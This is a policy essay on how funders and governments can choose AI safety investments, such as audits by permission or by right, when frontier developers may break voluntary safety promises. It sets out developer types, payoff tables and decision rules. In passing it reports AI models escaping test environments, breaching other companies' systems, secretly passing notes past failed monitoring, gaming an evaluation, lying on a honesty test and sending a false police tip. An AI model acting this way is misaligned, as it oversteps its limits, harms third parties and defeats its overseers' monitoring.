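# Safety investments that pay off whether or not frontier AI developers keep their word

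## The problem of paying for safety when promises may be broken

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. These models write software, carry out research and operate other computer systems, and the same abilities can cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, lists dangers that developers already have to guard against, such as false medical information, cyberattacks aided by a model and the theft of sensitive data.

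The developers have responded with public promises about safety, and the United States federal government has so far relied on these more than on legislation. Governments, charitable funders and research institutes also pay for safety measures, which they must choose without knowing whether the developers will keep their promises. If a developer keeps its word, some of that money duplicates work the company would have done anyway, but if it doesn't, a measure that depended on the company's cooperation may be worthless.

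### What developers promise

The most detailed commitments are the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, which describe the dangerous capabilities they will look for in their models and the precautions they will take if they find them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management standards. Most had hedged their critical commitments with conditional phrases and left the final decision to their own executives.

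Twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, also signed eight joint commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had failed to do so.

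More pledges followed in late 2026. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies pledged to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacked means of enforcement. A few weeks later, several developers accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is unclear whether those principles bind anyone.

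Other promises go directly to a government. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord of voluntary commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to install internal controls on their models, give the staff who oversee those controls enough authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In December a White House task force and the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for safety teams and evaluation partnerships, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and review committees. LaCasse reports that nobody yet knows what will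 happen to a company that misses a deadline.

### How a commitment differs from a law

A company cannot amend an inconvenient law. Laws also usually allow an authority to investigate violations and a court to punish them, but commitments allow neither. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the developers' own frameworks, the Seoul pledge and a set of White House commitments from July 2023. It concluded that under these arrangements developers revise their promises unilaterally and no institution can compel them to change, delay or withdraw a model. A developer that breaks its word may lose customers, staff or reputation, or it may lose nothing.

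General law applies to developers whatever they have promised. OpenAI faces a class action in California over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud statute. Such a suit seeks a remedy for past harm and does not oblige a company to run the test or staff the safety team it promised.

How much this matters is disputed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the White House accord on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Neither position rests on a long record, since the oldest of the commitments mentioned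 here is little more than three years old.

### Who is choosing, and what they can buy

Legislatures make these choices when they pass statutes and budgets. In the United States, the question will come before a new Congress in January 2027, and Bill Gates has already asked it for a standalone AI regulator. Agencies decide how to use their staff and powers. Philanthropic funders can pay for research or non-profit inspectors. Insurers decide what a developer must show before they will cover it, and public and private research institutes decide where to put a small number of technical experts. These bodies differ most in what they can compel. A legislature can give inspectors the right to enter, while a foundation can only pay inspectors whom the developer agrees to admit.

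Each of them can spend money, staff or political effort on safety investments. The main candidates are:

- compute monitoring, which means tracking the chips, data centres and large workloads that developers use to train and run models;
- independent evaluation, in which outsiders examine a developer's models and practices;
- whistleblower channels, through which employees can safely report a breach to someone who can use the information;
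- power to act, meaning the authority and the means to make a developer correct a breach or stop an activity;
- defences outside the companies, such as the AI tools for protecting critical infrastructure that two US senators urged the White House to speed up in November 2026;
- support for the developers' own safety work, for example through joint research with their safety teams.

The last of these depends heavily on the developer's goodwill, while the defences hardly depend on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends independent evaluation so that companies do not end up "grading their own homework", but the inspection it describes requires deep access to non-public information. Such evaluation therefore also depends on goodwill, unless somebody can insist on that access when the company refuses.

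### Why nobody can agree on one probability

The chance that developers will keep their word is hard to estimate, which makes it hard to base safety spending on it. Many companies have made many promises, and the promises are worded conditionally, so fair-minded observers can disagree about whether a company has broken one. Published documents do not settle the matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers had weakened their commitments without explanation, but it also warned that a developer with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. The chance of compliance also depends partly on how the money is spent, since a company has more reason to comply if it expects an inspection.

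Decision analysts call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the driving forces in a system relate to one another, how probable different values of the key variables are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Disputes about developers involve all three. People disagree about whether a company keeps its promises because of its founders' convictions or its fear of regulation, how likely it is to break them, and how much delay to a useful technology they would accept for a lower risk of disaster.

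RAND contrasts its approach with "predict-then-act" planning, which bases policy on a forecast. That can go wrong, as it did with the Channel Tunnel. Most forecasts of its traffic ignored budget airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposes asking instead which near-term actions would serve long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures.

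A reasonable objection is that a funder who declines to state a probability will probably act on one anyway, and nobody can criticise a private guess. Climate researchers have argued over the same point for years. The objection is weaker if the funder writes down the possible cases and what each investment would yield in each, because the funder can then add probabilities and see whether they change the choice.

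### Meaning a promise and keeping it

A breach is a developer's failure to do what it committed to, whether or not it acted in bad faith. Safety work costs money, so a company that spends less on it can undercut a rival that spends more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this puts steady pressure on companies to let their commitments erode. Others in a company may also fail to carry out a commitment its chief executive signed. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about model security at OpenAI went unheeded months before the Hugging Face hack.

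Governments have also had trouble keeping their promises. After the United Nations climate convention of 1992, several industrial countries set themselves targets for greenhouse gas emissions that they then found they could not meet. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak of the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that Japan expected its carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 to be 3.1% above the 1990 level, and that Canada also expected to overshoot. Those governments may well have been sincere when they set the targets. It is useful for a funder to know that a developer's leaders are sincere, but the funder still has to ask what would happen if keeping the promise became expensive.

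### Where "no-regret" policy comes from

"No regrets" became a policy slogan in the same climate negotiations. The science was uncertain, and American officials worried about the cost of cutting emissions. The administration of the first President Bush rejected binding targets and timetables. It wanted governments to adopt measures that were, in Hecht and Tirpak's words, "useful in their own right". Gray and Rivkin used the slogan in the title of their 1991 article on the administration's proposals, *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*.

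Energy efficiency became the standard example. A refrigerator that uses less electricity lowers its owner's bill whether or not the climate warms. *Saving Money and Reducing the Risk of Climate Change* (1991), from the American energy-efficiency institute ACEEE, argued that better cars, refrigerators and appliance standards could reduce carbon dioxide emissions at a net saving. By the mid-1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported agreement that efficiency gains of perhaps 10 to 30% above existing trends were possible over two to three decades at no net cost. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* defined no-regrets measures as those whose benefits, excluding climate benefits, at least cover their cost to society.

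Some of the difficulties with no-regrets climate measures carry over to AI. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* noted that most studies had left out part of the cost of putting such measures into practice. The IPCC (2007) pointed to poor information, distorted prices and benefits that markets do not reward as reasons people had not already adopted measures that paid for themselves. When an AI safety measure is said to be cheap and useful in every case, it is likewise worth asking who would have to run it and why nobody has yet paid for it. The IPCC also held that the risk of damage and ordinary caution justified going beyond no-regrets measures.

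### What regret means

In decision analysis, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have in the same situation. Suppose a traveller can buy a £30 ticket for one particular train or a £50 ticket for any train. If she buys the £50 ticket and her meeting ends on time, she has spent £20 more than necessary, so her regret is £20. If she buys the £30 ticket and the meeting overruns, she must buy a new ticket for £80. She has then spent £110 when £50 would have been enough, so her regret is £60.

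A no-regret investment in the strict sense is at least as good as every alternative in every situation considered. Neither ticket qualifies, because each is the worse purchase in one of the two cases. In the loose sense, the investment only has to be worth its cost in every situation. If the journey is worth £100 to the traveller, only the flexible ticket qualifies in this sense.

Few AI safety measures can meet the strict standard. Inspection costs money, and if a developer would have kept every promise without being inspected, that money would probably have done more good elsewhere. Inspection can still be no-regret in the loose sense, because it may catch an honest mistake and it gives a trustworthy developer a way to prove its claims to customers.

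Climate economists mostly used the loose sense too. The IPCC mentioned a stricter version, which also requires that a policy not block even better outcomes by locking a country into one path, but found that the literature had not adopted it. The extra condition seems worth having for AI, because a weak inspection scheme may be better than none in every case and still, once enacted, delay a stronger one for years.

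### The two mistakes

Someone choosing safety investments can trust a developer that then breaks its promises, or treat a developer as hostile when it would have kept them. The IPCC described a similar pair of risks in climate policy. A country that cuts emissions quickly may scrap power stations early and later learn that it didn't need to, while a country that delays may have to cut emissions faster afterwards and scrap more power stations.

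Misplaced trust does harm when a company breaks its promise and nobody outside the company can notice or respond. Training inspectors and passing laws takes time, so a government without this capacity may be unable to build it quickly enough. A government that builds nothing while it waits for better evidence makes the same mistake, because it is in practice relying on the promise.

Misplaced hostility toward a developer costs money, delays useful products, and takes up the time of the developer's safety staff. A developer that expects outsiders to use every disclosure against it also has reason to disclose only what the law requires. Where the law requires little, outsiders may end up knowing less about its models than before.

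## Listing the ways a developer can fail to keep its word

The harm from trusting a company that then breaks its promise depends on the kind of breach. When an inspector points out a missing safety test, a company that forgot the test will probably run it. A company that decided it could no longer afford the test will argue, and a company with something to hide may forge the result. A funder therefore needs finer categories than "honest" and "dishonest". Five types of developer cover most possibilities: reliable, careless, yielding, opportunistic and deceptive.

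### Five types of developer

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails until it has suitable safeguards.

A reliable developer keeps this promise even when it loses money by doing so. Outsiders would see test results for every model, and sooner or later they would see the company delay a product it could have sold. Until they see such a delay, they know only that the company keeps promises that cost it little.

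A careless developer also intends to keep its promise, but it makes mistakes and corrects them when told. It may run a test late, or leave out a standard technique and so underestimate what the model can do. Outsiders can distinguish it from a reliable developer by these errors, and from a yielding developer by when the errors happen. Careless errors happen in quiet months as well as before launches, and some waste the company's time. If the errors cluster before launches and always save work, competition is the likelier cause.

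A yielding developer intends to keep its promises but drops them when competition or government pressure makes them hard to keep. It often does so publicly, publishing a new version of its policy and explaining why. Outsiders would see a good record, then see the developer drop a promise around the time of a rival's release or an official's demand. It still keeps the promises that nobody is pressing it to drop, including those that nobody checks.

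An opportunistic developer keeps only the promises that someone monitors and can enforce. It runs the tests that a law requires or a large customer asks about, interprets vague wording in its own favour and neglects its other commitments. Unannounced inspections of things nobody has examined before reveal this neglect most clearly. If asked a direct question, the company may refuse to answer or rely on a technicality, but it does not falsify its records.

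A deceptive developer conceals its breaches. It might publish a clean test result from a different model, or keep a failed test out of the files it shows to auditors. Its public record can look as good as a reliable developer's, or better, since it has no reason to admit small errors. Evidence against it has to come from a source it does not control, such as an employee, a victim or a data centre's records.

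A company can be of different types for different promises. It might be reliable about testing, because its research team takes pride in the work, but opportunistic about sharing information with governments. It can also change type when it replaces its chief executive, goes public or loses its lead over a rival. The label therefore describes a company's conduct on a particular promise over a particular period.

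### Three attempts to score the record

Researchers have had the most time to examine the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House starting in July 2023. The signatories promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report what their models could and could not do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied the promises about particular models only to systems more powerful than any then released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

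In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters; the whole team settled the rest. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

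A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but does not disclose how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Other scores are too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they make no models that produce either. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. That may reflect better conduct or just more published documentation. The scores are two years old, and they do not show whether the pledge changed what any company did.

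*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the promises themselves. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, but a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The study's comparison of successive versions helps more in telling the types apart. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the councils that oversaw its framework with "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification, whereas Anthropic published a long explanation of its own retreat in 2026. An open explanation fits a yielding developer better than an opportunistic one, though either could produce one.

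The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices as well as their written policies. For the summer edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The indicators include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a grade partly measures cooperation and agreement with groups like the institute.

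| Scorecard | What it scored | Companies | Highest | Average or median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | 53% (average) | Apple, 13% |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Strength of written safety frameworks | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | 18% (median) | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Expert grades for safety practice | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | D- (median) | Mistral, F |

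The rankings differ. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its written framework but much lower in the institute's index. All three scorecards rely heavily on documents and answers that the companies control, so a capable, deceptive developer could score well on any of them.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them cited competitors' conduct. This finding depends less on the panel's judgment than some others, because anyone can compare the texts of the pledges.

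### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A competitor-contingent clause makes a developer's promise depend on what other developers do, usually by letting it relax a safeguard when a rival goes ahead without one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit versions at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

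OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm the release rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's wording is looser and allows it to adjust its security if, for example, a model offers nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker protection.

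The reasoning behind such clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company that refuses the same help loses business and may prevent nothing. Williams and colleagues showed that this holds only if the second company knows what its rival's model can do and how well it is protected, although developers have trouble measuring even their own models. The terrorist must also know about the less protected model and be able to switch to it, and the two models together must be no more useful than either alone. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the reasoning mostly fails, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

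Small reductions in safety can also add up. Each company compares itself with the others, finds that its own contribution to the risk is minor, and loosens its safeguards a little, until the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues note that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

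These clauses make it harder to identify a developer that gives in to pressure, because it can drop a safeguard and still truthfully say it kept its word. A funder would be wise to treat a promise with such a clause as a commitment to stay somewhat more careful than the least careful serious rival.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic changed its promise more openly than the others. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence that required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. At that time, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency. It broadened this exception in October 2024 and removed the unilateral pause commitment in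 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company expects to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, but will aim to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This reverses the usual clause, such as OpenAI's, under which the higher standard applies until a rival abandons it.

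The company argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It replaced the old pledge with new duties, including publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

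Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that if the pledge had always depended on other companies, the old policy could have said so directly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

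Anthropic behaved as a yielding developer on this promise. It publicly gave up an expensive commitment because of competition, and explained why. It may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but a funder who had counted on that pause in 2023 would still have lost the protection by 2026.

A related episode looks more opportunistic. SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that before the law took effect, Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy it and left its detailed promises in its voluntary policy. As a result, the promises a court could enforce were the weaker ones. Most corporate lawyers would advise the same approach, and a company that expected a penalty for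 every missed goal would probably set itself easier goals.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The most recent large promise in the United States is the accord of 29 September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

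1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment means, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. It looks in particular at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and it ensures that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
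3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Trump's "morally binding" accord carries no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump said AI firms should police themselves, although the accord's text acknowledges that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

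The accord's four layers resemble good practice in banking, and a company that carried them out seriously would be safer. But signing the accord is weak evidence that a company will keep its word, because reliable, opportunistic and deceptive developers would all sign it. The accord asks for "robust" controls without defining a minimum, and each company partners with an auditor who reports to the company's own board. The companies' next actions will be more informative, such as whom they appoint as auditors and whether a board committee ever delays a product.

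### What companies did when safety got in the way

Some companies have already had to choose between a safety rule and a product. Gallagher describes several cases for the Midas Project, which tracks when companies change or violate their AI safety policies. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

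OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against a misaligned model at that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

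That month, Google released a much improved version of its Deep Think mode and pointed to tests of an earlier model. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations confirming that the model was safe to launch.

Each of these companies released the product and then interpreted its own rules so that it had complied. An opportunistic developer would do this, but so might a careless one that had drafted its rules badly. No outside body had the authority to decide whether a company had been opportunistic or careless. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases cannot show how often companies hold a product back.

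In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

The company gave up a product launch, which is better evidence of reliability than any signature. OpenAI had also paused training twice in three months after its models escaped from test environments (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Basu adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

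The circumstances weaken the inference somewhat. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came one day before the White House signing and after a summer of damaging publicity, so even an opportunistic developer had reason to be careful. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years.

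### Early and late disclosure

How a company reports its own failures is another test, most directly of the deceptive type. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed several ways in which it had fallen short of its own policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It said it was now tracking the missing techniques. This is how a careless developer behaves at its best. But Anthropic dealt with the lateness partly by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which made the policy easier to comply with by loosening its requirements.

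The failures of 2026 were far more serious. Anthropic reported four cases, by Mascellino's count, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Gioino notes that the company also admitted running the models without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned and said they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

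A company trying to conceal these incidents is unlikely to have published all this. But Anthropic has not always been quick to detect and report incidents. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

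The facts about OpenAI's largest incident came out in stages. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Fortune then reported that OpenAI's own models were responsible. They had broken out of a test environment to look for the answers to an evaluation. According to Gioino, it later emerged that the models had breached a second company and had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test. Its technical report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing.

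Late disclosure of this kind has at least two explanations: OpenAI may have withheld what it knew, or it may not have known. The failure of its monitoring makes ignorance plausible, and the order in which the public learned the facts does not show when the company learned them. According to Duball's summary of company emails seen by the New York Times, executives called for faster testing of models, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This suggests that the company gave way to commercial pressure on one promise, then was careless about another when it failed to see the consequences.

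Even investigators who have the records may struggle to establish what happened. Alan Chan of the research group GovAI told reporters that the AI tools investigators had used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

### How far the record can tell the types apart

Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges, so nobody should plan as if all developers will keep a promise once it becomes burdensome. But OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold, and Anthropic published facts that embarrassed it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every promise is a pretence.

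Yielding is the easiest failure to recognise, since companies usually announce it. A careless developer is hard to tell from an opportunistic one unless someone can look inside the company and check whether it keeps unmonitored promises less often than monitored ones. It may be impossible to tell a reliable developer from a skilled deceptive one using published material alone.

A long run of kept promises can be weak evidence that a company is reliable. In an invented example, a funder thinks a company is equally likely to be reliable or yielding, and a yielding company keeps 95% of its easy promises. If the company keeps ten easy promises in a row, the probability that it is reliable rises only from 50% to about 63%, because a yielding company would do the same about 60% of the time. If a yielding company would keep a very difficult promise only one time in five, seeing the company keep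 one such promise would raise the probability from 50% to 83%. Neither observation would help distinguish a reliable company from a deceptive one that could fake the evidence perfectly.

Few promises in the record were expensive to keep, and keeping such promises is becoming more expensive. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A pause of several months would cost their investors far more than it would have in 2023. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company will accept a short delay, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to fall a year behind a rival.

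Breaches also become harder to establish as the stakes rise. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, said that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had judged unreasonably under that pressure. But the developer is the first to judge whether a burdensome promise applies, and outsiders may be unable to identify a clear breach until the model is already in use.

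## Scoring an investment when the developer's honesty is unknown

A funder usually has to choose an investment before it knows which type of developer it is dealing with, but it can estimate what the investment would yield with each type. Decision analysts put such estimates in a payoff table, which has a row for each option and a column for each possible situation. The columns could be the five types of developer, but two are enough to show the method, one for a developer that keeps its word and one for a developer that breaks it.

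Each cell holds the investment's net payoff in that situation, which is its benefit minus its cost, compared with spending nothing. The units can be money or points on the funder's own scale, as long as a point is worth the same throughout the table. The column for a broken promise is harder to fill in, because people who propose a safety measure tend to describe how it works when everyone cooperates. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) similarly criticises current AI safety policies for assuming control and not taking failure seriously.

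### Five questions about who controls what

Five questions help to fill in that column:

1. Who supplies the evidence?
2. Who grants access?
3. Who can end the arrangement?
4. Who acts on the result?
5. Who pays?

A safety investment can lose some or all of its value when a developer breaks its word if that developer controls the evidence, evaluators' access, or whether the evaluations continue. How it loses value depends on the type of developer. A deceptive developer can forge a test result that it wrote up alone. An opportunistic developer shows evaluators only what it must. A yielding developer, which gives in to competitive pressure, may welcome evaluators for two years and then end the contract when a rival releases a better model.

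Letting the developer control what happens after a fault is found does little harm if the developer is careless, because a careless developer fixes a fault when someone points it out. The other types may not fix it. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, leaves the developer in control because outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and it is up to the developer to act on the result.

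Who pays an inspector matters because the payer can usually choose the inspector and decide whether to rehire them. But a compulsory levy, which a public body collects and spends, uses the developer's money without giving the developer that influence. So if the developer pays, the funder should also ask whether the developer could refuse to pay.

Here is how the answers might look for four options. The developer can refuse or end an audit by permission, while an audit by right rests on a law or a binding contract. In a halt, the government assumes the worst and stops the development of more capable models.

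| Option | Evidence | Access | Can end it | Acts on the result | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the developer's own safety programme | Developer | Developer | Developer or funder | Developer | Funder |
| Audit by permission | Developer and auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Often the developer |
| Audit by right | Developer and auditor | Law or contract | Legislature or court | Regulator, if it has the power | Public budget or levy |
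| Assume the worst and halt | Government inspectors | Law | Government | Government | Government, and customers who lose products |

A single "developer" answer can ruin an investment, so it would be a mistake to treat the number of such answers as a score. For example, an inspector who has every legal power but reads only documents that the company wrote will learn little about a deceptive developer.

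### Putting numbers in the table

Suppose a government can afford only one of the four options. The payoffs below are invented.

| Option | Word kept | Word broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the developer's own safety programme | 10 | −2 |
| Audit by permission | 8 | 2 |
| Audit by right | 6 | 7 |
| Assume the worst and halt | 1 | 9 |

Funding a developer's own safety programme is the best use of the money if the developer keeps its word, because its staff already know the models. If the developer breaks its word, the payoff is negative, because the government loses the money and may also believe the programme's reassuring reports.

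An audit that depends on the company's permission takes up some staff time. It is still slightly useful if the company breaks its word, since the auditor may find something before the company ends access, and ending access is itself a warning. A legal right to audit requires a statute, lawyers and permanent inspectors, which makes it an expensive way to check a cooperative company. It is more useful with an uncooperative company because inspectors can find what the company would have hidden. A halt prevents most of the harm that a company could do by breaking its promises, but if the company is reliable, a halt mostly deprives people of useful products.

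### What each decision rule selects

The rules below all work from the same table. In the formulas, u(x, s) is the payoff of option x in situation s.

**Dominance.** Option x dominates option y if it is at least as good in every situation and better in at least one:

u(x, s) ≥ u(y, s) for every s, and u(x, s) > u(y, s) for some s

A halt and both kinds of audit dominate spending nothing, which scores 0 in both columns. None of the four options dominates another, because their order in one column is the reverse of their order in the other, so none is a no-regret investment in the strict sense. In the loose sense, all four qualify except the developer's own programme, which loses 2 points after a breach.

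**Expected value.** A government that is willing to state a probability p that the developer will keep its word can weight the two columns accordingly and choose the option with the highest result:

EV(x) = p × u(x, kept) + (1 − p) × u(x, broken)

This gives 12p − 2 for the developer's own programme, 6p + 2 for audit by permission, 7 − p for audit by right and 9 − 8p for a halt. A halt is best when p is below 2/7 (about 29%), audit by right when p is between 2/7 and 9/13 (about 69%), and the developer's own programme when p is above 9/13.

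No value of p makes audit by permission the best choice. Suppose the government split its money equally between the developer's own programme and audit by right, and each half bought half the payoff. The split would score 8 points if the developer kept its word and 2.5 if it didn't, while audit by permission would score 8 and 2. But if audit by permission scored 3 after a breach instead of 2, it would be best for any p between 67% and 71%. When a one-point change in a guess could make an option the best choice, the funder should examine the guess more closely before discarding the option.

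Each promise has its own probability of being kept. A government might think a company is 80% likely to publish its test results and 20% likely to delay a valuable product. With these payoffs, the government would fund the company's own programme for the first promise and insist on a halt for the second.

Expected value also shows the most a government could gain by finding out whether a developer is honest. At p = 50%, audit by right yields 6.5 points on average. A government that could learn the truth before choosing would get 10 half the time and 9 the other half, or 9.5 on average. Perfect knowledge would therefore add only 3 points, and research into a company's character is never perfect. If waiting for such research would lose more than 3 points, the government should act without it.

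**Maximin.** Abraham Wald, a mathematician, proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

choose x to maximise the smallest u(x, s) over all s

The worst outcomes are −2 for the developer's own programme, 2 for audit by permission, 6 for audit by right and 1 for a halt, so audit by right is the maximin choice.

**Minimax regret.** The statistician Leonard Savage applied the same caution to regret, choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

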